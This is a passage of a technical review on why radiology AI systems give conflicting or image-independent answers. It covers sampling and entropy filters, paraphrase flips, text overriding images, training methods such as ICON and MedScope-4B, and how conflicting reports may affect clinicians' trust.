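When a system withholds a report, a person has to write it. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, instead studied ways of combining the sampled reports into a better one. They drew 32 reports per X-ray from each of 13 generator set-ups and counted how many of the 32 reported each of 14 findings. The count describes what the generator tends to write, so if 20 of the 32 report an effusion, this does not mean the patient has a 62.5% chance of having one. If a generator can't detect hazy nodules, all 32 reports may say there are none.

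The same votes can also lead to different findings, depending on the threshold for accepting one. A majority rule accepts a finding if at least 17 of the 32 reports contain it. Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with a threshold tuned for the best F1 averaged over the 14 findings, an average that gives rare findings as much weight as common ones. On IU-Xray, a small public collection, the tuned threshold raised this average by 0.055 but lowered the F1 for all findings pooled together by 0.142. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether catching more rare findings is worth the extra errors on the others, because sampling more reports won't settle that.

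Another option is to keep the sampled report that agrees best with the rest. Which report is kept depends on the measure of agreement. On MIMIC-CXR, choosing by RadGraph instead of CheXbert labels raised the RadGraph score and lowered the CheXbert score in all 13 set-ups. Better findings also did not reliably produce better reports. When Zhao and colleagues turned the chosen findings back into text, the new report sometimes dropped correct findings along with false ones.

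A report generator can also use its uncertainty while writing. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, trained a generator to re-examine a region of the X-ray whenever its reasoning contains a hedge such as "may" or "could be". Its reports matched the radiologists' better than those of competing systems, but that comparison doesn't show whether repeated runs agree more often.

### Grouping short answers by meaning

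For short answers, it is possible to sort the samples by meaning and measure how scattered they are. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times. The same model then grouped answers that implied each other. If $P_i$ is the share of the 15 answers in group $i$, the discrete semantic entropy is

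$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_i P_i \log_{10} P_i.$$

It is 0 if all 15 answers mean the same thing and 1.18 if they all differ. A split of 12 to 3 gives 0.22.

Discarding every question with entropy above 0.3 raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, but left only 334 of the 706 questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3% on the 499 questions that remained. (The abstract gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't match the study's results for the two sets of images.) The method cost about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, mostly for comparing the answers with each other.

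The filter kept mainly easy questions. Of the 334 it kept for GPT-4o, 294 were about the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ shown. One of the two sets had 125 questions about abnormalities. The filter kept 11 of these for GPT-4o, which answered 4 correctly. It kept 31 for GPT-4.1, which answered 3 correctly, a slightly lower share than it got right before filtering. The filter was least useful on the questions that matter most for lesions, though these are old models and newer ones should do better.

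The threshold doesn't carry over to yes/no questions either. With only two possible answers, the entropy can't exceed 0.301, so a threshold of 0.3 would reject only a split of 8 to 7. A split of 9 to 6 gives 0.292 and passes.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) measured the repeatability of the leading models of 2025 in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Three people each ran the same 50 difficult cases through five chatbots, which had to name a single diagnosis for each case. Graders scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers used a statistic called kappa to measure how well the scores from different runs agreed (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give).

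| Model | Accuracy | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0.64 |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 0.53 |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | −0.01 |

These figures are a limited measure of conflicts because kappa compares grades, not diagnoses. Two runs that name different wrong diseases both get 0 and count as agreeing. Claude Opus 4.1 was wrong nearly every time, so its grades varied too little for kappa to be informative. Datta and colleagues call this "poor reproducibility", but the model may have given the same wrong diagnosis on every run.

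They also describe a contradiction within a single answer. In its reasoning about one abnormal chest X-ray, GPT-5 listed a slender heart and low diaphragms, signs of overinflated lungs, but concluded that the X-ray was normal. Comparing final answers between runs would not reveal this kind of contradiction.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question can change the answer even when the model always picks its most likely output. For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan paired 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 rewordings written by a language model. A second language model kept only rewordings that should have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. This excludes rewordings such as "Can pneumothorax be ruled out?", which reverses the correct answer.

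The range of 3% to 37% mentioned earlier is the share of rewordings that changed the answer. The flip rate, which is the share of questions with at least one such rewording, is higher. If a fraction $f$ of rewordings change the answer independently, a question with $K$ rewordings flips with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^K.$$

For MedGemma-4B on PadChest, the X-rays from a Spanish hospital, $f$ was 13.1% and questions had four rewordings on average, which gives 43%. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured 42.4% on 3,812 PadChest questions. A model that seems fairly stable from its $f$ can therefore reverse its answer to more than 40% of questions under at least one rewording.

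Swapping in a synonym, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Reordering the sentence changed 10% to 15%. Changing how the question asked about the presence of a finding had the largest effect, altering 25% to 35% of answers. An example is changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", a difference a doctor would hardly notice.

To explain the flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. In MedGemma-4B, one feature was strongly active for formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and nearly inactive for casual ones ("Big heart?"). Formal wording pushed the model towards "no" and casual wording towards "yes". In 158 cases where rewording had flipped the answer, they cancelled the change in this feature. On average this undid 45% of the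 shift between "yes" and "no", and reversed 23 of the flips completely. The feature therefore causes some of the flips in this one model, but most remain unexplained.

Switching the feature off for every question reduced MedGemma-4B's flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 10.8% and its accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" reduced the flip rate to 12.4% and requires no access to the model's internals. But a fixed template can hide the uncertainty in an answer without reducing it. The result on a borderline X-ray then depends on the wording the developer happened to choose.

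Asking a question several ways may not be necessary to find these borderline cases. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, computed the entropy of a single answer,

$$H = -p \ln p - (1 - p) \ln (1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes". It is highest when $p$ is 0.5, where a small push from the wording is enough to flip the answer. In a fine-tuned MedGemma-4B on PadChest, a question that flipped had higher entropy than one that didn't about 82% of the time. Setting aside the 20% of questions with the highest entropy cut errors from 8.6% to 3.3% and flips from 12.1% to 5.7%. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and they tested it only on yes/no questions.

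### When the accompanying text decides

In a hospital, a model often receives text from the patient's record along with the image. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases as normal or abnormal from an X-ray and the accompanying text. They then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table shows the share of answers that were correct for the original patient.

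| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray swapped | 82% | 82% |
| Text swapped | 18% | 17% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |

A model that used only the text and was right 83% of the time would score 17% after the text was swapped. Both models score almost exactly that. They do better than chance with the X-ray alone, so they can extract something from it, but the X-ray has almost no influence on their answers once text is available.

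How serious this is depends on what the text contained. Restrepo and colleagues describe it in one place as a report with the radiologist's findings and in another as the patient's clinical history. Following a report that already states the diagnosis is reasonable, though dangerous if the report belongs to another patient. Ignoring the X-ray is much harder to justify if the text gives only the reason for the examination.

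Irrelevant text had a smaller effect. Adding five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84%, but MedGemma 1.5's from 85% to 71%. Restrepo and colleagues also tried four wordings of the request. Qwen-2 VL gave the most consistent answers across them when it had both text and image, with a kappa of 0.80. Given only the X-ray, it was right 50% of the time, which is chance. Its answers were stable because it used only the text, which barely changed between wordings.

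### Consistent answers without the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, turned this into a general objection to using consistency as a measure of safety. They asked yes/no questions about chest X-rays, reworded each one five times, and then asked the original again without the image. This puts each case into one of four categories:

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
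|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every rewording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Answer depends on the wording | Fragile | Worst |

They tested MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, along with versions they had fine-tuned for consistency. The fine-tuning trained each model to give the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" when a question was reworded.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR: flip rate | MIMIC-CXR: Dangerous | PadChest: flip rate | PadChest: Dangerous |
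|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 25.5% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
| Same, 5 layers fine-tuned | 20.4% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 53.8% |
| Same, all 34 layers fine-tuned | 4.1% | 78.6% | 23.8% | 60.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Same, fine-tuned | 21.8% | 56.4% | 25.4% | 44.7% |

LLaVA-Rad's flip rate on PadChest is the best in the table, but none of its 732 answers there was Ideal. Fine-tuning MedGemma-4B made its answers more consistent but less dependent on the image. The training always included the image, but its objective didn't require answers to depend on it, so the model could easily succeed by learning a standard answer to each question. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, making it less consistent and more dependent on the image.

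Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the flip rate and the Dangerous share was −0.89. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, because only a consistent answer can be Dangerous. A model with a flip rate of 80%, for example, can't have more than 20% of its answers in that category. A fairer comparison takes the Dangerous answers as a share of the consistent ones, which gives a correlation of about −0.57 when computed from the published counts. This is suggestive at best, because it is based on only ten points from two families of models.

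Answers that ignore the image are harder to spot when they have low entropy, meaning the model is confident in them. A model that has learned to answer "yes" to any question about an enlarged heart will do so confidently, whatever the X-ray shows. On PadChest, Dangerous answers had lower entropy on average than Fragile ones. A filter that sets aside uncertain answers would therefore remove many Fragile answers, which depend on the image, and keep Dangerous ones, which ignore it. Repeated sampling would also miss the Dangerous answers, because a model this confident will give the same answer on every run.

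### What an unchanged answer can prove

An answer that stays the same without the image doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. A model might say "yes" by default when it has no image, and say "yes" with the X-ray because it shows an obvious effusion. The correct answer was "yes" for 81% of the PadChest questions. If a model answered "yes" to every question without an image and read every X-ray perfectly, 81% of its answers would stay the same, and those answers would count as Dangerous in this test if they were also consistent.

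LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% is well above that, so a high share of "yes" answers can't explain it. Still, it is slightly too strong to say the model ignored the image, because removing it noticeably changed the model's probabilities in all but 0.5% of cases, though almost never by enough to change the answer. The 53.8% and 60.7% for the fine-tuned versions of MedGemma-4B are harder to interpret, since a perfect reader could produce them. MIMIC-CXR is a better guide because half of its correct answers were "yes", so a perfect reader would be at about 50%. The version with all layers fine-tuned reached 78.6% there, although on only 98 questions.

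Answers in the Ideal category depend on the image, but the image can make them worse. MedGemma-4B gave 80 Ideal answers on PadChest and got 5 of them right. Because each question had only two possible answers, the model must have been right about the other 75 before it received the X-ray. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad got all 219 of its Ideal answers wrong.

These results may partly reflect how the X-rays were prepared. On the same number of PadChest questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan reported an accuracy of 78.7% for the original MedGemma-4B in their entropy study, against 42.3% in *Consistent but Dangerous*. The entropy study describes rescaling PadChest's 16-bit images to the 8-bit format the model takes, a step the earlier paper doesn't mention. If the earlier runs skipped it, the models received distorted images, which would explain why the images did so much harm. The fine-tuned version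 also did much better in the entropy study, with 91.4% accuracy and a flip rate of 13%, but its training in that study rewarded accuracy as well as consistency.

Sadanandan and Behzadan checked their categories in other ways. Replacing the X-ray with a black image left 97% to 100% of Dangerous answers unchanged. Replacing it with random X-rays from other patients left 78% to 97% unchanged, compared with 26% to 77% of Ideal answers. These results support the distinction between the categories, but a random replacement may also show the finding, so it is unclear how many answers should have changed.

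### Swapping in an X-ray with a known label

Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by choosing replacement X-rays by their labels, as described earlier. Their summary score subtracts the share of correct answers that change when the new X-ray has the same label from the share that change when it has the opposite one. This is equal to

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

on the replacement X-rays. A model that always gives the same answer to a question scores 0, whatever that answer is and however many correct answers are "yes". Gemma-4-26B scored 31 out of a possible 100, MedGemma-1.5-4B 30, Qwen3-VL-32B 23 and Mistral-Small-4-119B 1. A simple classifier that received only the image scored 42, so the information was there to use.

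The same model can also seem to rely on the image heavily or only moderately, depending on how the tester removes it. Given random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three models that used the image answered "no" whenever they answered, and kept only 25% to 41% of their correct answers. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64%, and Gemma-4-26B declined to answer.

MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received only the questions, was right 55.3% of the time on the full set of 2,548 questions, ahead of two models that also received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes". On questions about whether a finding was present, its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 49.4%, which is no better than chance. Any accuracy figure for a model that reads X-rays should come with a text-only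 model's score on the same questions.

Lotfinia and colleagues then covered the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 34% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, while covering an equal area elsewhere changed 15%. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 18% and 14%. The models were also less confident, on average, in the answers that depended on the marked area. Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 82% in those answers and 94% in the rest. This fits the earlier finding that confident answers are not necessarily based on the image.

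Two radiologists took the same test. Covering the marked area changed 38% of one's correct answers and 13% of the other's. Their instructions were to judge from the rest of the image, and one of them considered only half of the marked areas accurate. A model that keeps its answer when the marked area is covered may be doing what a good radiologist does. But the radiologists were right on 86% and 82% of 200 balanced cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

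*VIHD* (2026) samples one set of answers normally and another with parts of the image hidden from the model, then groups all the answers by meaning and computes a single entropy. If the two sets differ, the method gives less weight to meanings that come from the hidden-image answers. If they are nearly the same, it treats the hiding as a minor disturbance and gives more weight to the meanings they share. That is sensible for a question such as "Is this an MRI?", but a model that ignores the image would also produce two nearly identical sets, and the method would presumably rate its answers as reliable.

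Report generators often receive the reason for the examination or the previous report, and either can reveal the finding even though no question names it. The equivalent test for full reports would keep that text fixed, swap in an X-ray with the opposite finding, and check whether the report changes to match.

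## Training methods that reduce conflicting reports

Sadanandan and Behzadan found that fine-tuning MedGemma-4B for consistent answers made it rely less on the image. A good training method therefore has to reduce conflicts while keeping the output dependent on the lesion. Researchers have judged most methods for full reports by accuracy alone. The method they have tested most thoroughly for image reliance is for answering yes/no questions.

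### ICON: find the lesion, then describe it

ICON, a system built by Hou and colleagues, writes full reports on chest X-rays. It starts with a classifier that learned to recognise CheXbert's categories from the labels of past reports, so nobody had to draw boxes around lesions. The classifier first lists the abnormalities it detects in the whole image, then scans the image in windows. On an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each window is 384 pixels wide and moves 128 pixels at a time, giving six positions in each direction and 36 in all. For each abnormality on the list, ICON keeps the highest-scoring window.

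A second network takes that window and the patient's current and previous X-rays, and assigns attributes from a list of 30 for each abnormality. For a pleural effusion, these include "small", "trace", "layering" (fluid spread out along the chest wall) and "subpulmonic" (fluid trapped under the lung). The generator then writes the report from the X-rays, the windows and the attributes.

The windows show nodules in more detail, because the classifier takes images of 256 × 256 pixels. A 10 mm nodule on an X-ray 400 mm wide is about 6 pixels across in the whole image and 17 in a window. But the list of abnormalities comes from the whole image, so a nodule missed there is never examined in more detail. The classifier found only 18.7% of lung lesions, and the finished reports mentioned 17.7%. In every category except "No Finding", the reports mentioned a smaller share of the positive cases than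 the classifier found.

### Blending two effusions

ICON's other component is lesion-aware mixup, which applies only during training. For each lesion, the program retrieves a second one with the same abnormality and a similar report, and blends the two:

$$Z^* = 0.75\,Z_1 + 0.25\,Z_2.$$

The attribute network's loss uses the same weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.75\,\text{BCE}_1 + 0.25\,\text{BCE}_2.$$

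Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct yes/no label. $\text{BCE}_1$ uses the first lesion's attributes as the correct labels, and $\text{BCE}_2$ uses the second's.

Suppose the first effusion is small and layering, and the second is small and subpulmonic. The last column shows the probability that minimises the loss for each attribute.

| Attribute | First effusion | Second effusion | Best probability for the blend |
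|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layering | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Subpulmonic | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Trace | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network learns to label a mixture of two different-looking effusions "small" with full confidence, and to give lower confidence to the attributes they don't share. The generator trains on the same mixture, apparently with the first patient's report as its target, so it learns to write the same report when the lesion looks a little different. This could also teach it to overlook a real difference. If the second effusion is larger but its report doesn't give a size, the generator still learns to write "small".

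Hou and colleagues tested ICON by adding its components one at a time. CON is the average share of clinical terms that generated reports on equivalent patients have in common, and F1 measures agreement with the radiologists on CheXbert labels.

| Version | MIMIC-CXR: CON | MIMIC-CXR: F1 | MIMIC-ABN: CON | MIMIC-ABN: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added components | 0.175 | 0.278 | 0.183 | 0.306 |
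| With lesion windows | 0.245 | 0.423 | 0.253 | 0.352 |
| With windows and attributes | 0.334 | 0.462 | 0.286 | 0.356 |
| With mixup as well (full ICON) | 0.351 | 0.464 | 0.316 | 0.360 |

Mixup contributes the least to the rise in CON on both datasets, even though it is in the paper's title. It accounts for about a tenth of the total rise on MIMIC-CXR and nearly a quarter on MIMIC-ABN. Hou and colleagues give no margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether a second training run would reproduce the gain of 0.017 on MIMIC-CXR.

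The lesion windows account for most of the improvement in accuracy. On MIMIC-CXR, the attributes raise CON by 0.089 but F1 by only 0.039. Some of the rise in CON may come from shared vocabulary, because the attributes are RadGraph terms from a fixed list and CON counts shared RadGraph terms. A generator that draws on the list will repeat the same terms more often even if its findings are no more consistent.

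### Giving the writer a list of findings

Other systems also locate findings before they write the report. *Anatomy-Guided Radiology Report Generation With Pathology-Aware Regional Prompts* (Gao, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two detectors on chest X-rays. One outlines 29 anatomical regions and the other draws boxes around 21 kinds of finding. The system matches findings to regions by how much their boxes overlap, then gives the model that writes the report a list with one entry per region. Adding this list raised the F1 on CheXbert labels from 0.381 to 0.470, and the average share of abnormalities that the reports mentioned from 32.3% to 43.7%.

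This improvement does not necessarily reduce conflicts. If those averages applied to every finding and errors fell at random, the conflict rate for equivalent patients, using the earlier formula $2s(1-s)$, would be 44% without the list and 49% with it. The rate is highest when a system finds half of the abnormalities, so the version with the list would have to find more than 68% of them to conflict less often than the version without it.

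The list should help more with contradictions within a single report. An earlier system, RGRG, writes a separate sentence for each region without information about the others. In one example from Gao and colleagues, it reported a moderate effusion on the right and later reported no effusion in the same image. In an expert evaluation, 14% of RGRG's reports could have led to serious harm, compared with 3% for the new system. The rate was also 3% for two other systems that had no regional lists, so the list alone can't explain the difference.

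A list of findings also gives people something to inspect, which a basic report generator lacks. If two reports conflict, a developer can check whether their lists already conflicted. However, the model that writes the report may rely too heavily on the list. Gao and colleagues train this model with correct lists taken from annotations, but in use it receives the detectors' lists, including any mistakes. ICON has a similar weakness. In one case, its classifier wrongly detected a lung opacity and the report then described one.

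*SliceWorld*, the CT system that keeps lesion information in a separate internal component, is an extreme example. When its developers inserted the lesion information from another patient's scan, the report described an adrenal mass like that patient's, even though this contradicted the original scan. The other findings in the report did not change.

### Teaching the encoder to outline and classify

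Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *U-VLM*, build the same skills into the image encoder and pass no list or outline to the writer. Their encoder first learns to outline organs and lesions on CT scans, then to classify abnormalities. They then freeze it, and a small language model learns to write full reports from its features. Here are their results on chest CTs from CT-RATE, with F1 computed from the abnormalities that the reports mention:

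| What the encoder learned first | F1 of the reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.062 |
| Outlining organs and lesions | 0.232 |
| Classification | 0.292 |
| Outlining organs, then classification | 0.399 |
| Outlining organs and lesions, then classification | 0.409 |

Lesion outlines added little once the encoder could outline organs. One possible reason is that automated models, not people, produced the lesion outlines for CT-RATE. The version with the most detailed organ outlines reached an F1 of 0.415 on CT-RATE. On an abdominal CT dataset that came with its own lesion outlines, adding them raised F1 from 0.592 to 0.620.

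The writing stage still loses findings. A classifier on the best encoder reached an F1 of 0.555, compared with 0.415 for the reports. Replacing the small language model with one about 40 times larger made the reports worse, with an F1 of 0.275 at best. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that U-VLM can invent measurements, and in one example it changed the number and side of a patient's kidney lesions. F1 on a yes/no label for "kidney lesion" would not reflect either change, although either could make the report conflict with the next one on the same patient.

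### Dual-loop training for poor images

Zhu and colleagues want findings to stay stable when the image is blurred or badly exposed. Their dual-loop method uses the three quality grades they assigned to MIMIC-CXR images. At each training step, the program randomly divides the grades into two groups, $S$ and $Q$. The inner loop calculates what the model's parameters $\theta$ would become after one ordinary step on group $S$:

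$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(S; \theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the reports, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The outer loop measures the loss of this trial model on group $Q$ and adjusts the real parameters to reduce it. For small steps, that loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(Q; \tilde{\theta}) \approx \mathcal{L}(Q; \theta) - \alpha\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(Q; \theta) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(S; \theta).$$

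The last term lowers the loss when the two gradients point the same way, so learning from one grade of image also helps with the other. For example, a model might have only two parameters, one that responds to the shadow of an effusion and one that responds to graininess. If the gradients are (2, 1) for sharp images and (2, −1) for poor ones, their dot product is 4 − 1 = 3. The effusion parameter adds 4 because its gradient is the same for both grades, while the graininess parameter subtracts 1 because its gradients have opposite signs.

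Zhu and colleagues applied this to R2GenGPT and measured the F1 of its reports on CheXbert labels:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Dual-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| Mildly substandard | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Severely substandard | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| 669 other low-quality images | 0.286 | 0.307 |

The method clearly helped with mildly poor images but made almost no difference on the worst ones, where improvement would matter most. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the ordinary version was trained on the same mixture of good and poor images. If it wasn't, some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the two loops.

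Better average accuracy on poor images doesn't show that the model reports the same findings from a poor and a good image of the same patient. Zhu and colleagues give no consistency score for their 100 retake pairs. If a very poor image hides the lesion completely, the safe output is a request for another X-ray, which this training doesn't reward.

### Training on erased lesions

The methods so far train models on ordinary images, in which the lesion and its surroundings change together. Gurram and colleagues instead trained MedScope-4B, a small model that answers yes/no questions, on images edited like the ones in their erasure test. They started from the open model Qwen3.5-4B, froze its image encoder and trained a small set of added parameters in three stages.

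In the first stage, the model learned the expected answers for 16,000 images: originals, images with the lesion erased, control edits, lesion-free images and deliberately degraded copies. In the second stage, it produced four answers per image and trained on the best one. A correct answer usually earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, or 4 if the image still showed a critical type of lesion. The scoring was the same for images with erased lesions and naturally lesion-free images, so the model gained nothing by detecting an edit. The third stage mixed 5,000 images with ordinary medical questions to preserve the model's general ability.

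MedScope-4B reported 9.6% of the lesions that had been erased from images, compared with 42.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and 41.1% for the best commercial model. It was still correct on 84.9% of images that contained a lesion, about the same as the commercial models. Its evidence sensitivity gap (ESG), which measures how much more often it denied a lesion in erased images than in control edits, was 0.758.

A general habit of answering "absent" does not explain the improvement. When Gurram and colleagues replaced the edited images with lesion-free ones, keeping the share of "absent" answers the same, the first stage alone gave an ESG of only 0.215, against an average of 0.741 with the edited images. Control edits also mattered. A version trained with erasures but no control edits denied 43.2% of intact lesions after TELEA, an editing program not used in its training, changed another part of the image.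 Adding control edits reduced this to 16.0%.

### What changed on real images

None of this helped on unedited colonoscopy frames. On the REAL-Colon pairs, MedScope-4B's natural ESG was 0.243, exactly the same as Qwen3.5-4B's, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466. Gurram and colleagues then trained first-stage models with and without edited images, and with and without unedited frames from other colonoscopy videos. (In the first two rows, the figures for edited images are averages of three training runs.)

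| Images added to training | ESG on edited images | Natural ESG on REAL-Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 0.279 | 0.214 |
| Edited images | 0.741 | 0.223 |
| Unedited colonoscopy frames | 0.260 | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.744 | 0.505 |

Each kind of training image improved only the matching test. Training on edited images also made the model less likely to report polyps in real frames. The share of polyps it found fell from 52.4% to 35.9%, which cancelled out most of the benefit of fewer false reports. Gurram and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an image with the lesion erased discourages guessing from the surroundings but adds no new example of a lesion.

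MedScope-4B also missed many lesions in data from other sources. On four datasets not used in its training, it was correct on 47.6% of the images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. It reported all 48 pneumothoraces as absent. The first training stage had included only four images with a pneumothorax, and the expected answer was "absent" for 80% of the questions that named one. Adding X-rays from 300 patients, half of whom had a pneumothorax, enabled a new version to find 53 of 100 pneumothoraces in other patients.

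Gurram and colleagues then trained MedScope-4B-N, adding unedited colonoscopy frames and more chest X-rays to the training data. At a hospital that had supplied no training images, its natural ESG was 0.612, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B and 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon, though its lead over Gemini could be due to chance. On the four outside datasets, its accuracy on images with a lesion rose to 60.7%, still well below Gemini's. However, it also reported 22.0% of the erased lesions as present, up from 8.3%, which reversed some of the earlier improvement.

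The results from the new hospital also allow a rough estimate of conflicts between equivalent cases, again assuming that errors fall at random and treating every answer that isn't a denial as a report of a polyp:

| Model | Two frames without a polyp | Two frames with a polyp |
|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B-N | 2% | 47% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31% | 41% |

MedScope-4B-N would almost never produce conflicting reports about a healthy bowel. On frames with a polyp, it would produce them slightly more often than Gemini because it misses more polyps.

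The evidence on free text is limited. In the 36-image description test, MedScope-4B mentioned none of the erased lesions, but it also mentioned only 47.2% of the lesions that were still there, fewer than any of the three commercial models did. Its free-text ESG was higher than theirs, but with so few images the difference could be due to chance.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) presents a related method, CORAL, which trains on pairs of similar-looking images that have different correct answers. A model that gives both images the same answer must get one wrong. The paper tests models with the real image, a blank one, a scrambled one, a similar image with a different answer, and no image, but none of these tests changes only the lesion.

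### Stability and image reliance compared

| Method | What it aims to keep stable | Output | Compared on equivalent patients | Tested for image reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Descriptions of similar lesions in different patients | Full reports | Yes, with CON | Not reported |
| Regional lists | Findings across the sentences of a report | Full reports | Not reported | Not reported |
| U-VLM | Nothing directly; it aims for better image features | Full reports | Not reported | Not reported |
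| Dual-loop training | Findings across image quality | Full reports | Not reported | Not reported |
| MedScope-4B | Answers when an edit leaves the lesion intact | Mostly yes/no answers | Not reported | Yes, with erased lesions and blank images |

ICON would be the natural system to test next because Hou and colleagues have released its code and trained models. A tester could replace the current X-ray with one showing the opposite finding and check whether the report changes. ICON also receives the patient's previous X-rays, so the tester should keep those fixed at first and then remove them. If the report still describes an effusion from last month's X-ray when the current one shows clear lungs, some of ICON's consistency comes from the patient's history.

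Developers could also train report generators on images with a lesion erased. The target for each of these images would be the radiologist's report without the sentences about that lesion, and the target for an image with a control edit would be the full report. Someone would have to check that the remaining sentences don't depend on the erased lesion, as a closing summary often does.

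## What conflicting reports do to clinicians' trust

Hou and colleagues developed ICON partly because they expected clinicians to lose trust in a report generator that contradicts itself. They write in the abstract that such a system "would severely erode users' trust", and that consistency therefore matters even more than accuracy for a system's credibility. In the introduction, they write more cautiously that consistency "might even" matter more. They did not base either claim on a measurement of trust.

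They cite two 2020 papers in support, one by Qayyum and colleagues and the other *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare*, by Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury. The second is a viewpoint article with no original data. Asan and colleagues list many influences on trust, including users' education, their past experience and a system's reliability, which means that it performs a task "predictably and consistently". They also suggest that preventing small changes in a model's input from causing large changes in its output can help to build trust. This supports the idea that inconsistency can reduce trust, but they don't estimate by how much or rank consistency above accuracy. They also argue against maximising trust, because a clinician who accepts everything will accept the errors too.

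Conflicting reports can affect care through lost trust only if clinicians notice the conflict, blame the AI system for it, rely on the system less and then treat patients differently. The evidence on these steps comes from studies of detection software, yes/no advice, weather forecasts and general chatbots, not from studies of full generated reports.

### Noticing a conflict

Radiologists usually read one patient's images at a time. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a Korean hospital that expects each radiologist to read at least 500 X-rays a month. Suppose that 115 of these show a pleural effusion, which is the rate in MIMIC-CXR, and that a report generator finds about 90% of them. The radiologist will then see about 12 draft reports that miss an effusion. If all the effusions were equivalent, each of those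 12 drafts would conflict with the other 103, making more than 1,200 conflicting pairs. But the radiologist experiences this as 12 errors, because noticing a conflict would require remembering a similar X-ray from last week and its draft report.

Another generator might also miss 12 effusions, but always the thinnest ones, so it would rarely give conflicting reports on equivalent patients. The radiologist would correct 12 drafts either way. The pattern could still matter, because a radiologist can learn to check for thin effusions but can't anticipate random misses. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error.

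Other kinds of conflict are easier to notice:

| Reports that conflict | What a reader needs in order to notice | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| On two patients | A memory of the other patient's image and report | The lesions differ |
| On one patient at different times | The earlier report, which is normally on file | The disease has changed |
| From two versions of the software | Both versions' output on one image | The update |
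| From two runs on one image | A second run | None |

Clinicians are most likely to notice a conflict when reading follow-up images, because they normally compare a new X-ray with the previous one. If one day's draft describes a moderate effusion and the next day's reports no effusion, the conflict will stand out. If a hospital generates only one draft per image, its clinicians will never see two runs on the same image contradict each other.

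### Blaming something else

A doctor who notices that an effusion has disappeared from the reports may conclude that the fluid has drained. The doctor then trusts the report generator as much as before and may stop a treatment that the patient still needs, which is arguably worse than losing trust in the software.

In March 2021, Shin and colleagues' hospital replaced lesion detection software that covered three kinds of finding with a version that covered nine. On the X-ray of a 57-year-old woman with pneumonia and an effusion, only the newer version marked the effusion. When Shin and colleagues surveyed the hospital's doctors four months later, 83.3% of clinicians and 84.6% of radiologists preferred the newer version. The older version did not cover effusions, so it had not made an error on that X-ray. Still, the survey result suggests that users can accept a change in output when they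 know the reason for it.

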